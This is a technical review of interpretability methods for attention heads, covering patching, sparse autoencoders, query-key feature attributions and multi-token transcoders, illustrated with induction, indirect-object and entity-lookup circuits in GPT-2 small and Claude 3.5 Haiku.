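# Induction, indirect-object and entity-lookup circuits reanalysed with attention decompositions

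## What attention heads do and how circuits were first found

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Most of its parts work on one token position at a time. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions, each taking it from earlier tokens and adding it to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still routinely study, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

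Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. From about 2021, researchers in the field traced several simple behaviours to small groups of attention heads. They call such a group and the connections inside it a circuit. They found most of these circuits by replacing a head's internal values and observing how the output changed. Researchers later split the internal quantities of the heads in these circuits into smaller parts to find out what in the text makes a head attend to one token rather than another.

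Three behaviours have served as test cases for both kinds of work. Induction means continuing a pattern that has already occurred. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Indirect object identification means picking the right name to come next, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Entity lookup means retrieving whatever the context has tied to a name, such as "lamp" after "Ann holds the coin and Tom holds the lamp. The object that Tom holds is the".

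### One attention head, step by step

Every token position has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as a learned embedding of the token. Each layer applies a linear map to this vector to get its input, then adds its output back to the vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding the negative of that output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose notation most later work follows, describes the residual stream as a communication channel between all layers.

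Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices. At the query position $i$, where it will write its result, it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$. At each key position $j$, up to and including $i$ itself, it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The attention score is the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

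(Real models also divide the score by a constant and normalise the residual stream before the head reads it. Neither matters for the argument here.) The softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

Suppose that a head at the final "to" of the Mary-and-John sentence gives "Mary" a score of 3, the first "John" a score of 1 and the second "John" a score of 0, with very low scores everywhere else. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. So a property that all the names share, such as being a name, can explain why the head attends to names at all, but not why it prefers Mary.

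Finally, the head averages the values with these weights, applies $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the residual stream at position $i$. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from the attended position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing where to attend.

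The separation causes errors, which they could observe in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it attends back to "keep" from either preposition and copies the same information each time.

Heads in different layers can also work together, because later heads read what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether the earlier head changes the later head's queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues' account of induction uses K-composition, in which an early head writes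 at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt", and a later head's key at "Sally" includes this information.

### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

Researchers mostly use activation patching to find which heads matter for a behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence about Mary and John, and the experimenter stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a near-copy with a different right answer. For instance, changing the second clause to "Mary gave a drink to" makes the answer "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces the output of one component, such as a head, with its stored value from the clean run. If the prediction moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information that matters for the answer.

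The usual yardstick is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. To compare heads, researchers rescale the effect of a patch:

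$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the clean prompt gives +3.5, the corrupted prompt gives −3.5 and the patched run gives 0, the head scores 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between the right and wrong names to the probability of the right answer. The logit difference ignores components that raise both names equally, and it is close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. But it can mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong name's logit and so look like a success.

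The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. These tests can give different results when two heads are involved. If both heads are needed, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting either one disrupts the behaviour. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect.

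Ablation removes a component's contribution without requiring a matched second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later layers depend on the average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was carrying but keeps whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that it carries a name. A small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a head does not contribute. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that write the answer most directly, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

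A head's output can reach the prediction by many routes, and ordinary patching changes all of them at once. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only one connection. It takes a sender head's output from a second prompt, lets that output alter only the query, key or value of a chosen receiver head, and keeps every other head between them at its original output. The layers after the receiver then run as normal. This let the researchers show that a particular head acts on another head's query, not just that both heads matter.

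Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. The researcher hypothesises which paths matter, feeds every other path an unrelated text, and measures how much the output changes. The proportion of the behaviour that the hypothesis explains is one minus the ratio of this change to the change when all paths receive the unrelated text.

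Results from these methods depend on seemingly minor choices. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the Mary-and-John task with two kinds of corruption, swapping the repeated name and adding random noise to its embedding. The two corruptions identified different sets of heads, and each identified only one of the three heads that copy the name to the output when the effect was measured by logit difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a patch may carry several correlated variables at once, or put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. A circuit claim is strongest where patching and ablation agree and the result also holds on held-out examples.

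### Features and sparse autoencoders

The individual coordinates of a residual stream do not correspond to recognisable properties, so researchers look for features to describe what a head responds to. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name".

Models appear to represent far more properties than a residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it is why a single coordinate rarely has one clear meaning.

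A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of feature directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. In the form that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x = \sum_m f_m(x)\, d_m + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

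Here $d_m$ is a feature direction of length one, $f_m(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active (never negative, and zero for most features on any given token), and $b$ is a fixed bias. The error term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. The equation is exact only with this term included. The original model uses the whole activation, including the error, so an explanation in terms of features alone can miss part of what the model computes.

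Dictionaries of this kind also cast doubt on naming a head after one job. Kissane and colleagues manually inspected the ten features most strongly tied to each head in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of a small sample of features per head, but it suggests that a label like "induction head" describes only what a head does on the prompts researchers studied.

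### Which content raised the score

Suppose that patching has shown a head's output to be essential for predicting "Mary", and that the head attends mostly to "Mary". Its attention score there comes from a query vector at the final "to" and a key vector at "Mary", each of which is a sum of many features. The query might carry "avoid John" or "avoid the second of the two names", and the key might carry "mentioned only once". Any of these could produce the same attention and the same patching result on this sentence. They would produce different attention on other sentences, such as ones where the names are swapped or "Mary" appears twice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that locating a behaviour shows which parts of a network matter, but not what those parts compute.

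The gap persisted after researchers had features to work with. Kamath and colleagues had earlier built diagrams that trace a model's answer back through its features, but they kept the attention patterns frozen to make the tracing linear. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the diagram showed a strong direct link from the "Sally" token to the prediction "Sally". In effect, it showed that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there, which was the main question.

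Patching can also address this. Patching a path into a head's query or key shows which side of the score matters, and a well-chosen second prompt can vary one property while keeping the rest fixed. Swapping the order of Mary and John, for example, changes positions but not names. Kamath and colleagues credit earlier patching studies with uncovering QK mechanisms, including the ones that bind entities to their attributes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, still uses this approach. It recomputes one head's scores for the image tokens with the query from one input and the keys from another, and leaves the values and all other heads unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the keys. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar method to study what a head carries. It patches in head outputs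 from a prompt that follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any effect that survives cannot depend on the particular tokens.

All of these tests can detect only properties that the experimenter has thought to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The patch finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that identify the subject as a political leader or set up a country as the answer, because both prompts share those properties. Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit with the signal that steers attention away from "John". They varied the name and its position separately and found that both mattered, position more than name, but wrote that they could not fully explain what the two signals consisted of.

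## Splitting an attention score into query-key feature pairs

The residual stream at each position is a sum of features, so the dot product that gives the attention score expands into a sum with one term for each pair of query-side and key-side features. Kamath and colleagues call this sum a QK attribution. All the terms come from a single run of the model, and unlike in a patching test, the experimenter does not have to guess in advance which property of the text to vary. The largest terms are candidate explanations for why the head attended where it did.

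### Multiplying out the score

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream just before a head reads it turns $x_i$ into a sum of features $f_m(x_i)\, d_m$, plus the bias $b$ and an error term $\varepsilon_i$. It does the same for $x_j$. Write $\hat{x}$ for the part that the dictionary does reconstruct (features plus bias) and $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the QK circuit. Substituting both expansions into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_j$ gives

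$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} = {} & \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W d_n && \text{(feature-feature)} \\
& + \sum_n f_n(x_j)\; b^\top W d_n && \text{(query bias, key feature)} \\
& + \sum_m f_m(x_i)\; d_m^\top W b && \text{(query feature, key bias)} \\
& + b^\top W b && \text{(bias-bias)} \\
& + \varepsilon_i^\top W \hat{x}_j + \hat{x}_i^\top W \varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_i^\top W \varepsilon_j && \text{(error)}
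\end{aligned}
$$

Each feature-feature term multiplies a coefficient by the two features' activations, which depend on the prompt. The coefficient $d_m^\top W d_n$ depends only on the model's weights and measures how strongly this head responds to feature $m$ at the query position together with feature $n$ at the key position. A pair with a large coefficient contributes nothing if either feature is inactive, and a pair with a negative coefficient lowers the score when both are active.

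The terms that pair the query bias with a key feature raise the score of any key with that feature, whatever the current token is. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found a head in GPT-2 small that attends to square brackets from every later token, and traced this mainly to a bias term paired with key-side bracket features. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector to every query and every key, which produces more terms of this kind.

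The terms with a bias on the key side have the same value at every key position, so they cancel in the softmax and do not affect where the head attends.

Kamath and colleagues keep the error terms in the sum, which makes it exactly equal to the attention score. But nobody can interpret the error terms, so a score that consists mostly of them remains unexplained. Ge and colleagues include an error term when they expand the residual stream, but write the score as a sum over feature pairs alone, so the sum is only as accurate as the dictionaries.

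With 50 active features at each position, one head has 2,500 feature-feature terms for one pair of positions. In practice, researchers sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

The choice of dictionary also affects what a term means. Kamath and colleagues use one dictionary for the whole residual stream at each layer. Ge and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the word embedding and for the output of each attention and MLP layer, which are the components that write to the stream. (An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position on its own.) The terms in Ge and colleagues' decomposition therefore also show where in the model each feature came from, but every dictionary adds its own error.

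### Normalisation and position

Most models normalise the residual stream before each attention head, so the attention score is no longer a simple sum over feature pairs. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which depends on all the features. Kamath and colleagues therefore replace the normalisation with a linear approximation before expanding the score, and fold any constant this adds into the bias.

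The simplest linear approximation fixes the divisor at its actual value on the prompt. The terms still add up to the true score, but they do not exactly predict the effect of removing a feature, because that would change the divisor for everything else. The divisor also varies between key positions, so the terms with a bias on the key side no longer cancel perfectly.

Position causes a different problem. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so position enters the expansion like any other component, and Ge and colleagues give it a term of its own. Many later models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that grow with the position of the token. This is equivalent to inserting a rotation $R$ that depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

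$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

The same pair of features can have a large coefficient when the tokens are adjacent and a small or negative one when they are fifty tokens apart. Kamath and colleagues write that their approach extends to models where this happens, but their analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt leaves out positional information.

*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* gives a way to keep a single matrix $W$ for each head. It moves the rotation into the token vectors. In the notation used here, it replaces $x_i$ with

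$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i$$

on the query side, where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$ and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, and does the same with $W_K$ on the key side. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ then gives the rotated query. The trick requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have stable pseudoinverses, which held in the three small models checked (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B). This is convenient for methods that factor $W$ into singular vectors, as later work on indirect objects does, because one factorisation serves every pair of positions. The dependence on distance does not go away, though. It moves into the features, each of which now has a different direction at each position.

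### Which term makes the choice

The softmax converts attention scores into weights, so the weight on one position also depends on the scores of the others. For example, suppose a text mentions two aunts, Aunt Mary Sue and Aunt Jane, and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". At this last "Mary", the query has two active features, "current token is Mary" and "aunt's name expected". Position A is the earlier "Sue" and position B is "Jane". The feature pairs contribute to the scores as follows.

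| Query feature and key feature | Position A ("Sue") | Position B ("Jane") |
|---|---|---|
| "current token is Mary" with "previous token was Mary" | 3.0 | 0 |
| "aunt's name expected" with "name of an aunt" | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total score | 4.6 | 1.6 |

If these are the only two positions, the softmax gives A a weight of about 0.95 and B about 0.05. Deleting the aunt pair changes the scores to 3.0 and 0 but leaves the weights the same. Deleting the Mary pair leaves a score of 1.6 at both positions, so the head splits its attention evenly. The difference in attention between the two names therefore comes entirely from the Mary pair.

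The size of a term does not show this. If the aunt pair contributed 6.0 at each position instead of 1.6, it would top the list for "Sue" at twice the Mary pair's contribution, but the weights would still be 0.95 and 0.05.

The aunt pair still affects how much attention "Sue" gets. Suppose the text also contains 100 other tokens, each with a score of 0. With both pairs, "Sue" gets a weight of about 0.49. Without the aunt pair, it gets about 0.17, because most of the attention goes to the other tokens. "Sue" gets about 20 times as much attention as "Jane" in both cases. The aunt pair explains why the head attends to aunts' names more than to other words, and the Mary pair explains why it attends more to "Sue" than to "Jane".

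An explanation of attention therefore needs a comparison position. For two key positions $j$ and $j'$, the softmax gives

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ij'}} = s_{ij} - s_{ij'}$$

and a feature pair contributes to this difference

$$f_m(x_i)\,\big[f_n(x_j) - f_n(x_{j'})\big]\; d_m^\top W d_n$$

Leaving normalisation and rotary embeddings aside, a query-key feature pair contributes nothing to the difference in attention score between two key positions when the key feature is equally active at both, however large the pair's term is at each. Some later work on indirect objects relies on this kind of comparison, under the name relative attention.

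Kamath and colleagues report a real case similar to the invented one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", they found that both kinds of pair contributed independently, with no strong cross terms such as "Mary" on the query side paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" on the key side. A single query direction matched with a single key direction cannot produce this pattern, so the head combines at least two matching rules. But the prompt names only one aunt, so the attributions at "Sue" do not show which rule would decide between two aunts.

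The reason a head attends most to one position can also lie entirely at the other positions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in the same model in *HeadVis*, which introduces a tool for examining heads. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities belong to one country when one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, one head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average from each. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. So the foreign city seems to get the most attention because the head suppresses the other four, and a list of terms computed only at the foreign city would barely show this.

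QK attributions include negative terms, and researchers can compute them at every position. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so they find them by manual inspection. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a priority rule, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, just by scoring the first kind higher. They studied only one query-key pair of positions at a time, and write that they would miss any such rule as a result.

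### Which head carried the information

A QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, and a large model has far too many such combinations to read every attribution. Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph to decide where to look. Its nodes are features, and its edges measure how much one feature contributed to another. For each edge between two positions, they compute head loadings, which measure how much of the edge each head carried.

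Take a source feature at position $s$ with activation $a_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature one layer later at position $t$ with activation $a_t$ and direction $d_t$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

and the term for head $h$ is its loading. (The rest of the edge passes through the MLP layer or straight along the residual stream.) The factor $A^h_{ts}$ is how much the head attends from the target position to the source position. The factor in brackets measures how far its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. A head needs both to get a high loading. Suppose one head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed factor of 0.1, while another has 0.3 and 1.0. The second head carries more than three times as much of the edge, even though the first attends more strongly.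 Its QK attributions are the ones that explain how this information reached the target.

This formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. Kamath and colleagues built their earlier graphs from transcoders, which are trained to replace a model's MLP layers and use sparse features instead of the original neurons. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and information can travel between them through a chain of heads, where one head moves it to an intermediate position and a later head moves it on from there. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a route can use one of twelve heads or none at each layer, so there are $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes across five layers, before counting the possible intermediate positions.

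Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to make every edge pass through at most one attention layer. They could replace the attention layers with trained substitutes, train sparse autoencoders on each attention layer's output and add those features to the graph, or train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. They chose the third because, with the other two, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

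Transcoders had made the path through the MLP layers linear, but the new graphs lose that linearity. An edge that passes through an MLP layer now relies on a gradient, which describes how the layer responds to small changes around the current prompt. That description may not hold for other prompts, or may be impossible to interpret. Several heads in the same layer can also still share an edge, which is why the loadings matter.

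Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by working in two stages. They first trace an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders with the attention patterns fixed. Then they pick the attention scores that mattered, expand those into feature pairs, and trace the features in each pair back the same way. The second stage can repeat, because one head's attention may depend on an earlier head's output.

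### Learning which pairs matter

A general-purpose dictionary is not an ideal starting point for explaining attention. Researchers train it to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including information that a given layer's heads ignore. Much of the variation in attention scores is also irrelevant because it occurs among low scores that the softmax turns into weights near zero.

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained two dictionaries to reconstruct attention patterns, one for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features. Each dictionary takes the normalised residual stream as input and outputs the queries or keys for all the heads in a layer. The main training objective was to match the original attention pattern, with a penalty to keep few features active. Because this objective compares patterns rather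 than scores, the dictionaries did not have to reproduce anything in the scores that cancels in the softmax.

The next step was to find which pairs of query and key features matter. The dictionaries' weights already give a coefficient for every pair in every head, about 69 million per layer in GPT-2 small (2,400 × 2,400 × 12). Wynroe and Sharkey warn against simply picking the largest, because the coefficients don't reflect how active the features typically are or whether the two ever occur in the same text in the right order. A model might even learn similar vectors for two features precisely because they never occur together, since the overlap then does no harm.

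They therefore trained a mask, a set of multipliers with one for each pair in each head, with a penalty that pushes multipliers towards zero. If $M$ contains the coefficients for one head, and $a^Q$ and $a^K$ are the feature activations at the query and key positions, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = (a^Q_i)^\top \left(M \odot \text{mask}\right) a^K_j$$

(plus a bias term), where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training again rewarded a match with the original pattern. In the three layers they studied, the mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

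This figure overstates how selective the mask is, because between 80% and 95% of the features in both dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active. In layer 6, for example, only 157 query features and 256 key features were live. Removing a pair that includes a dead feature doesn't change the attention scores. Among live features, the mask removed an estimated 80–90% of the pairs.

Substituting the reconstructed patterns into GPT-2 small preserved almost all of the performance that is lost when the patterns are deleted. Deleting them does fairly little damage, so this is a lenient test. Some of the surviving pairs made sense, such as a query feature for months paired with a key feature for numbers that might be the day. One query feature, active on a large share of tokens, was paired with a key feature for the start-of-text marker. Heads often attend to this marker when they have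 no useful information to move, so the pair may work as an off switch. Wynroe and Sharkey could not interpret many of the other features and pairs, and they thought their dictionaries were probably undertrained.

The two layer-10 heads they examined on indirect-object prompts had the same most active pair, whose key feature responds to names in general. Like the aunt pair in the invented example, this pair cannot select one name over another.

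Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find interpretable query-key components without training a dictionary at all.

### Feature pairs without a prompt

The coefficient $d_m^\top W d_n$ is available before the model reads any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, build a method on this. They take existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and score every pair of features from one layer in every head of the next:

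$$s^{h}_{mn} = \frac{(W_Q^h\, \bar{d}_m) \cdot (W_K^h\, \bar{d}_n)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_m$ is the feature's direction after normalisation, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors.

Without a prompt, there is no full residual stream to normalise, so each feature direction is normalised separately. Ranking features with and without this normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B gave an average rank correlation between about 0.88 and 0.99 at every sampled layer. The rankings therefore barely depend on whether features are normalised separately, but this does not show that separate normalisation matches the normalisation the model performs on real text.

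Liu and Deng then apply a softmax to each row of scores, as if each query feature divided its attention among all the key features in the dictionary. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of its attention. It counts as a key hub if the ten query features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with about 10% and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

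The two models are hard to compare, though. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, so each feature has more competitors, and a larger dictionary may split one concept into several features with lower scores. The simulated competition between features also differs from the competition in a real forward pass, where only a few hundred features may be active and positions compete, each position's score being a sum over many features.

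They tested the labels by removing features from real forward passes. For each specialist, they took the text that activates it most, deleted the feature, and measured the change in the attention pattern of the head identified from the weights. As a control, they deleted a non-specialist feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the specialist changed the pattern more than removing the control in 93–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, typically by a factor of at least 43. For key hubs, the change was larger than the control's in 88–98% of pairs, typically by a factor of at least 9.

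This is good evidence that the weights identify which features steer attention, but weaker evidence about feature pairs, because the test measured whether the head's attention changed, not whether it moved away from the key features that the scores predicted. Wynroe and Sharkey's objection to raw coefficients still applies, since a pair can have a high score even if its two features never occur together.

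### A cut-off that the attributions missed

Attributions on a prompt, by contrast, are accurate about that example, but a researcher still has to generalise from it. Luger and colleagues found a clear case of such a generalisation going wrong in an early-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which earlier work had studied for its role in tracking the width of a line of text. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The same head also attends from the second of these tokens back to the first, which is unrelated to line width.

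In QK attributions on individual examples, the main term paired a query feature for the particular three-digit token with a key feature for "current token is 1". This fits a head that joins the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999, which the attention patterns also suggested. When Luger and colleagues varied only the year in a prompt, however, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

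The attribution for 1776 was correct, but it does not determine the coefficient for "990", because "776" and "990" have different query features, each with its own coefficient with the "1" feature. Luger and colleagues needed the sweep to find the cut-off because reading more examples would have helped only if one of them happened to contain a year after 1986.

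## Splitting an attention layer's output into sparse features

Query-key feature pairs explain where a single head attends, but not what information it then moves. Other heads in the layer may also contribute to the same behaviour. Another family of methods therefore splits the output of the whole attention layer into sparse features and traces each feature back to the tokens it came from.

The attention superposition hypothesis is the reason for treating a layer's heads together. Under this hypothesis, a layer performs more operations than it has heads, so several heads may jointly perform one operation, and each head may take part in many. If so, a single head's QK attributions explain only part of an operation, mixed with parts of others.

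### Attention-output SAEs

Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder for each attention layer. Its input comes from each head $h$'s weighted average of values,

$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

before the head applies $W_O$. Kissane and colleagues joined the $z$ vectors of all the heads end to end. In GPT-2 small, this gives twelve blocks of 64 numbers, or 768 in all.

Concatenating the heads' outputs allows a single feature to draw on several heads, whereas a separate dictionary for each head would split such a feature. Taking the outputs before $W_O$ keeps each head's values in a separate block, while after $W_O$ the heads' outputs are already summed. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features on either side of $W_O$ because it is linear.

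Each feature direction $d_m$ therefore has one slice per head, $d_{m,h}$. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, and dividing by the total gives the head's share:

$$\text{share}_{m,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,h} \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{m,h'} \rVert}$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, the shares are about 57% and 43%. These shares depend only on the dictionary's weights, so they describe the feature in general and may be wrong for a particular prompt, where one of the two heads might contribute nothing.

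To test the dictionaries, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their reconstruction and compared the damage to the model's text predictions with the damage from zeroing the activations. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions avoided between 76% and 99% of the damage from zeroing, depending on the layer, with an average of 3 to 21 active features. They inspected 30 features in each layer and judged between 60% and 97% of them interpretable. Layer 6 of the larger Gemma-2B was harder to reconstruct. Its dictionary used 90 active features to avoid 75% of the damage. Because these percentages are relative to the damage from zeroing, even a high percentage can leave a sizeable loss in a layer that the model depends on heavily.

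They also examined a few features closely. One, from a two-layer model, activates on "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text, and it raises the probability that "board" comes next. They wrote a simple text-matching rule for this pattern, and the feature's strong activations agreed closely with it. In a million tokens, the feature missed 68 of the rule's matches, often because the text gave stronger reason to expect a different token. They found hundreds of similar features, each for a different next token.

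### Tracing a feature back with attention frozen

The shares say which heads write a feature but not which tokens it came from. Direct feature attribution answers this for a given prompt. The autoencoder computes each feature's activation as a weighted sum of the joined $z$ vectors, then sets negative results to zero. Write $w_{m,h}$ for the weights that feature $m$ applies to head $h$'s block. Leaving out bias terms, the sum before the cut-off at zero is

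$$\sum_h w_{m,h}^\top z^h_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; w_{m,h}^\top W_V^h x_j$$

Each term on the right is one head's contribution from one source position. Summing over positions gives each head's total contribution, and summing over heads gives each source token's total contribution.

For example, the head from earlier gives "Mary" a weight of 0.84 and the two mentions of "John" weights of 0.11 and 0.04. Suppose that only this head feeds a feature for "Mary comes next", and that $w_{m,h}^\top W_V^h x_j$ is 5 at "Mary" and −1 at each "John". The contributions are then 4.2, −0.11 and −0.04, so the feature's activation comes almost entirely from "Mary".

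This calculation treats the weight of 0.84 as fixed, just as the Aunt Sally diagram freezes its attention patterns. The result therefore shows what the head moved and from where, but not why it attended to that position.

Kissane and colleagues extended the method to trace features through several layers. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen at every step, they can split a source token's contribution among earlier attention features, then split those in turn. The recursion cannot pass through MLP layers because they are not linear.

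In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report adding attention-output features to their attribution graphs. The features showed at which layer and position attention acted, but they often resembled features that were already in the graph or that a reader could have guessed. The researchers also noted that these features do not help explain how attention patterns form.

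### Multi-token transcoders

An attention-output feature is visible only at the query position, after the information has arrived. Jermyn and colleagues wanted units that were visible at both ends. Their multi-token transcoder computes sparse feature activations $a_m(x_j)$ at every source position, moves them with a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes each along one direction $d_m$ at the destination:

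$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{m,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_m(x_j)$$

The numbers $\lambda_{m,h}$ form the feature's head loading vector. They are fixed after training, unlike the head loadings in an attribution graph, which depend on the prompt. Training minimises the squared error against either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer, with a penalty that keeps activations sparse. The mixture can also include a pattern in which each token attends only to itself, so a feature can imitate part of an MLP layer.

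In transcoders with 100,000 features trained on an 18-layer model, many of the features had attention patterns that a person could follow. One attended to whatever broke a repetition, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The attention weights can be negative, and a common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

Jermyn and colleagues also used the transcoders to test for attention superposition. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the model typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of the features connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence that operations are spread across heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues at the same company still had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in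 each head alone but clear across several heads together.

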